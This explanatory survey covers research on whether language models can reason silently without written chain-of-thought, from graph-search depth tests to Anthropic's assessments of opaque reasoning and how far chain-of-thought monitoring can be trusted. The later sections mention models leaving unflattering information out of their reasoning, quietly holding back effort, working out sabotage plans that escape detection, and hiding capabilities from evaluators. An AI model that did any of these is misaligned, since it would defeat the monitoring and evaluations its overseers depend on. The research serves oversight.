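Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) studied silent planning in *The Depth Ceiling*, using a task that requires no stored facts. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, with several branches of equal length leading out from a centre, and names the end point of one branch. The model must answer at once with the first point on that branch. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the connections, and each extra point on a branch adds a step. A model that guesses among the neighbours of the centre is right half the time with two branches and a tenth of the time with ten.

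They trained each model on graphs of a single depth and gave it feedback only on the final answer.

| Model | Training on the task | Greatest depth with above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | none, but solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Increasing the model's size helped greatly with handling more branches but little with handling longer ones. These depths are also generous, because a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. GPT-5.4 therefore has some ability at seven steps but does not handle that depth reliably.

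Models could carry out longer searches than they could learn by training on them directly. When Xu and colleagues trained models on six-step graphs, accuracy never rose above guessing. Yet the best models trained on shallower graphs did better than chance on graphs of up to eight steps. So the training signal was part of the problem. A model that gets credit only when every step is right receives no guidance while any step is wrong. When Xu and colleagues taught a model to write out the search from the end point back to the centre, it solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates.

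They interpret the ceiling as encouraging for monitoring, since models may have to write down any reasoning with many coordinated steps. But in earlier work that they cite, small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps ahead when trained on a mix of shallow and deep graphs. Ordinary training data also mixes easy and hard problems, so it may resemble that curriculum more than training at one fixed depth. GPT-5.4's limit of seven steps is some evidence that ordinary training had not taught deep search by early 2026. We can infer little from it about models with other architectures or about tasks that models have practiced often.

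A much simpler kind of silent planning already exists in fairly small models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The model has to represent the noun before it can choose the article. Only the models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. The task resembles a two-hop question, with "accountant" as the unstated bridge between the description and the article. But these steps are among the most common in English, so the success doesn't show that the same models could connect unfamiliar facts or hold a plan with many parts. On rhyming verse, the models tracked when a line was about to end and what it had to rhyme with, but even the large ones did not plan backwards from the rhyme.

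### Measuring silent work in minutes

Hops and graph steps count the links in one kind of chain. A no-CoT time horizon measures ordinary work instead, by the time that work would take a person. Researchers time skilled people on a set of problems, make the model answer each one immediately, and fit a curve to its success rate. A common choice is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. With h at four minutes and β at 1, a model would solve 80 per cent of one-minute problems and still solve 20 per cent of 16-minute ones. The horizon is therefore no guarantee that a model will fail beyond it.

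A model's horizon does not measure the depth of its reasoning, because a network can do in parallel some of the work that a person does one step at a time. A long horizon on such work is weak evidence that the model can solve problems that need many sequential steps.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon on mathematics at 50 per cent reliability was "much higher" with written reasoning than without. The public version gives no figure for either. A large gap doesn't mean that ability without written reasoning is small or has stopped growing. GPT-6 Astra, for example, later solved most of a set of competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning.

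### Anthropic's assessment of opaque reasoning

Anthropic uses "opaque reasoning" for thinking that doesn't appear in a model's readable text. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably too weak at opaque reasoning to work out a complex sabotage plan frequently and consistently without being easily detected. The evidence came from sabotage tasks, on which the model did poorly when researchers monitored or switched off its extended thinking, and from mathematics without written reasoning. This evidence is a better basis for the judgment than two-hop trivia because it measures how much the model's performance drops on the relevant kinds of task.

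The April assessment of Mythos Preview separates two claims that the argument about silent planning conflates. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning is complete and accurate, since studies have caught models leaving out unflattering information. Its narrower claim is that if some information is missing from the text, the model probably gets no benefit from step-by-step written reasoning about it. The model can still think about that information, but only as deeply as one forward pass allows.

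One test supports the narrower claim. The model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its written reasoning with a paraphrase, so it did not need any content hidden in the exact wording. The test covers only mathematics. A technical error had also let the reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, and Anthropic does not know whether this changed how the model reasons in writing.

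Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview should be significantly less capable at covert tasks than at open ones, provided that the task normally benefits from sequential reasoning. But Anthropic noted that some dangerous tasks, such as subtly holding back effort, may need little sequential reasoning, and it had no broad assessment of which dangerous tasks a model can do without extended thinking.

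Whether monitoring works also depends on why a model writes out its reasoning. A model that can't do a task without written reasoning has to keep writing it, but a model that writes out of habit could stop if training rewarded something else. Xu and colleagues stress this difference and cite evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the task requires it. Two-hop failures are evidence only about whether a model needs to write out its reasoning, and only for the facts and models that researchers tested.

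Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 still judged its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, although it rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour "low", up from "very low" in the April update. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the claim about covert capabilities was probably true for now but doubted the evidence, which comes from evaluations. A model that recognised an evaluation might not show what it can do. Anthropic's report acknowledges that the claim could be wrong, and that several of its other conclusions would then fail.
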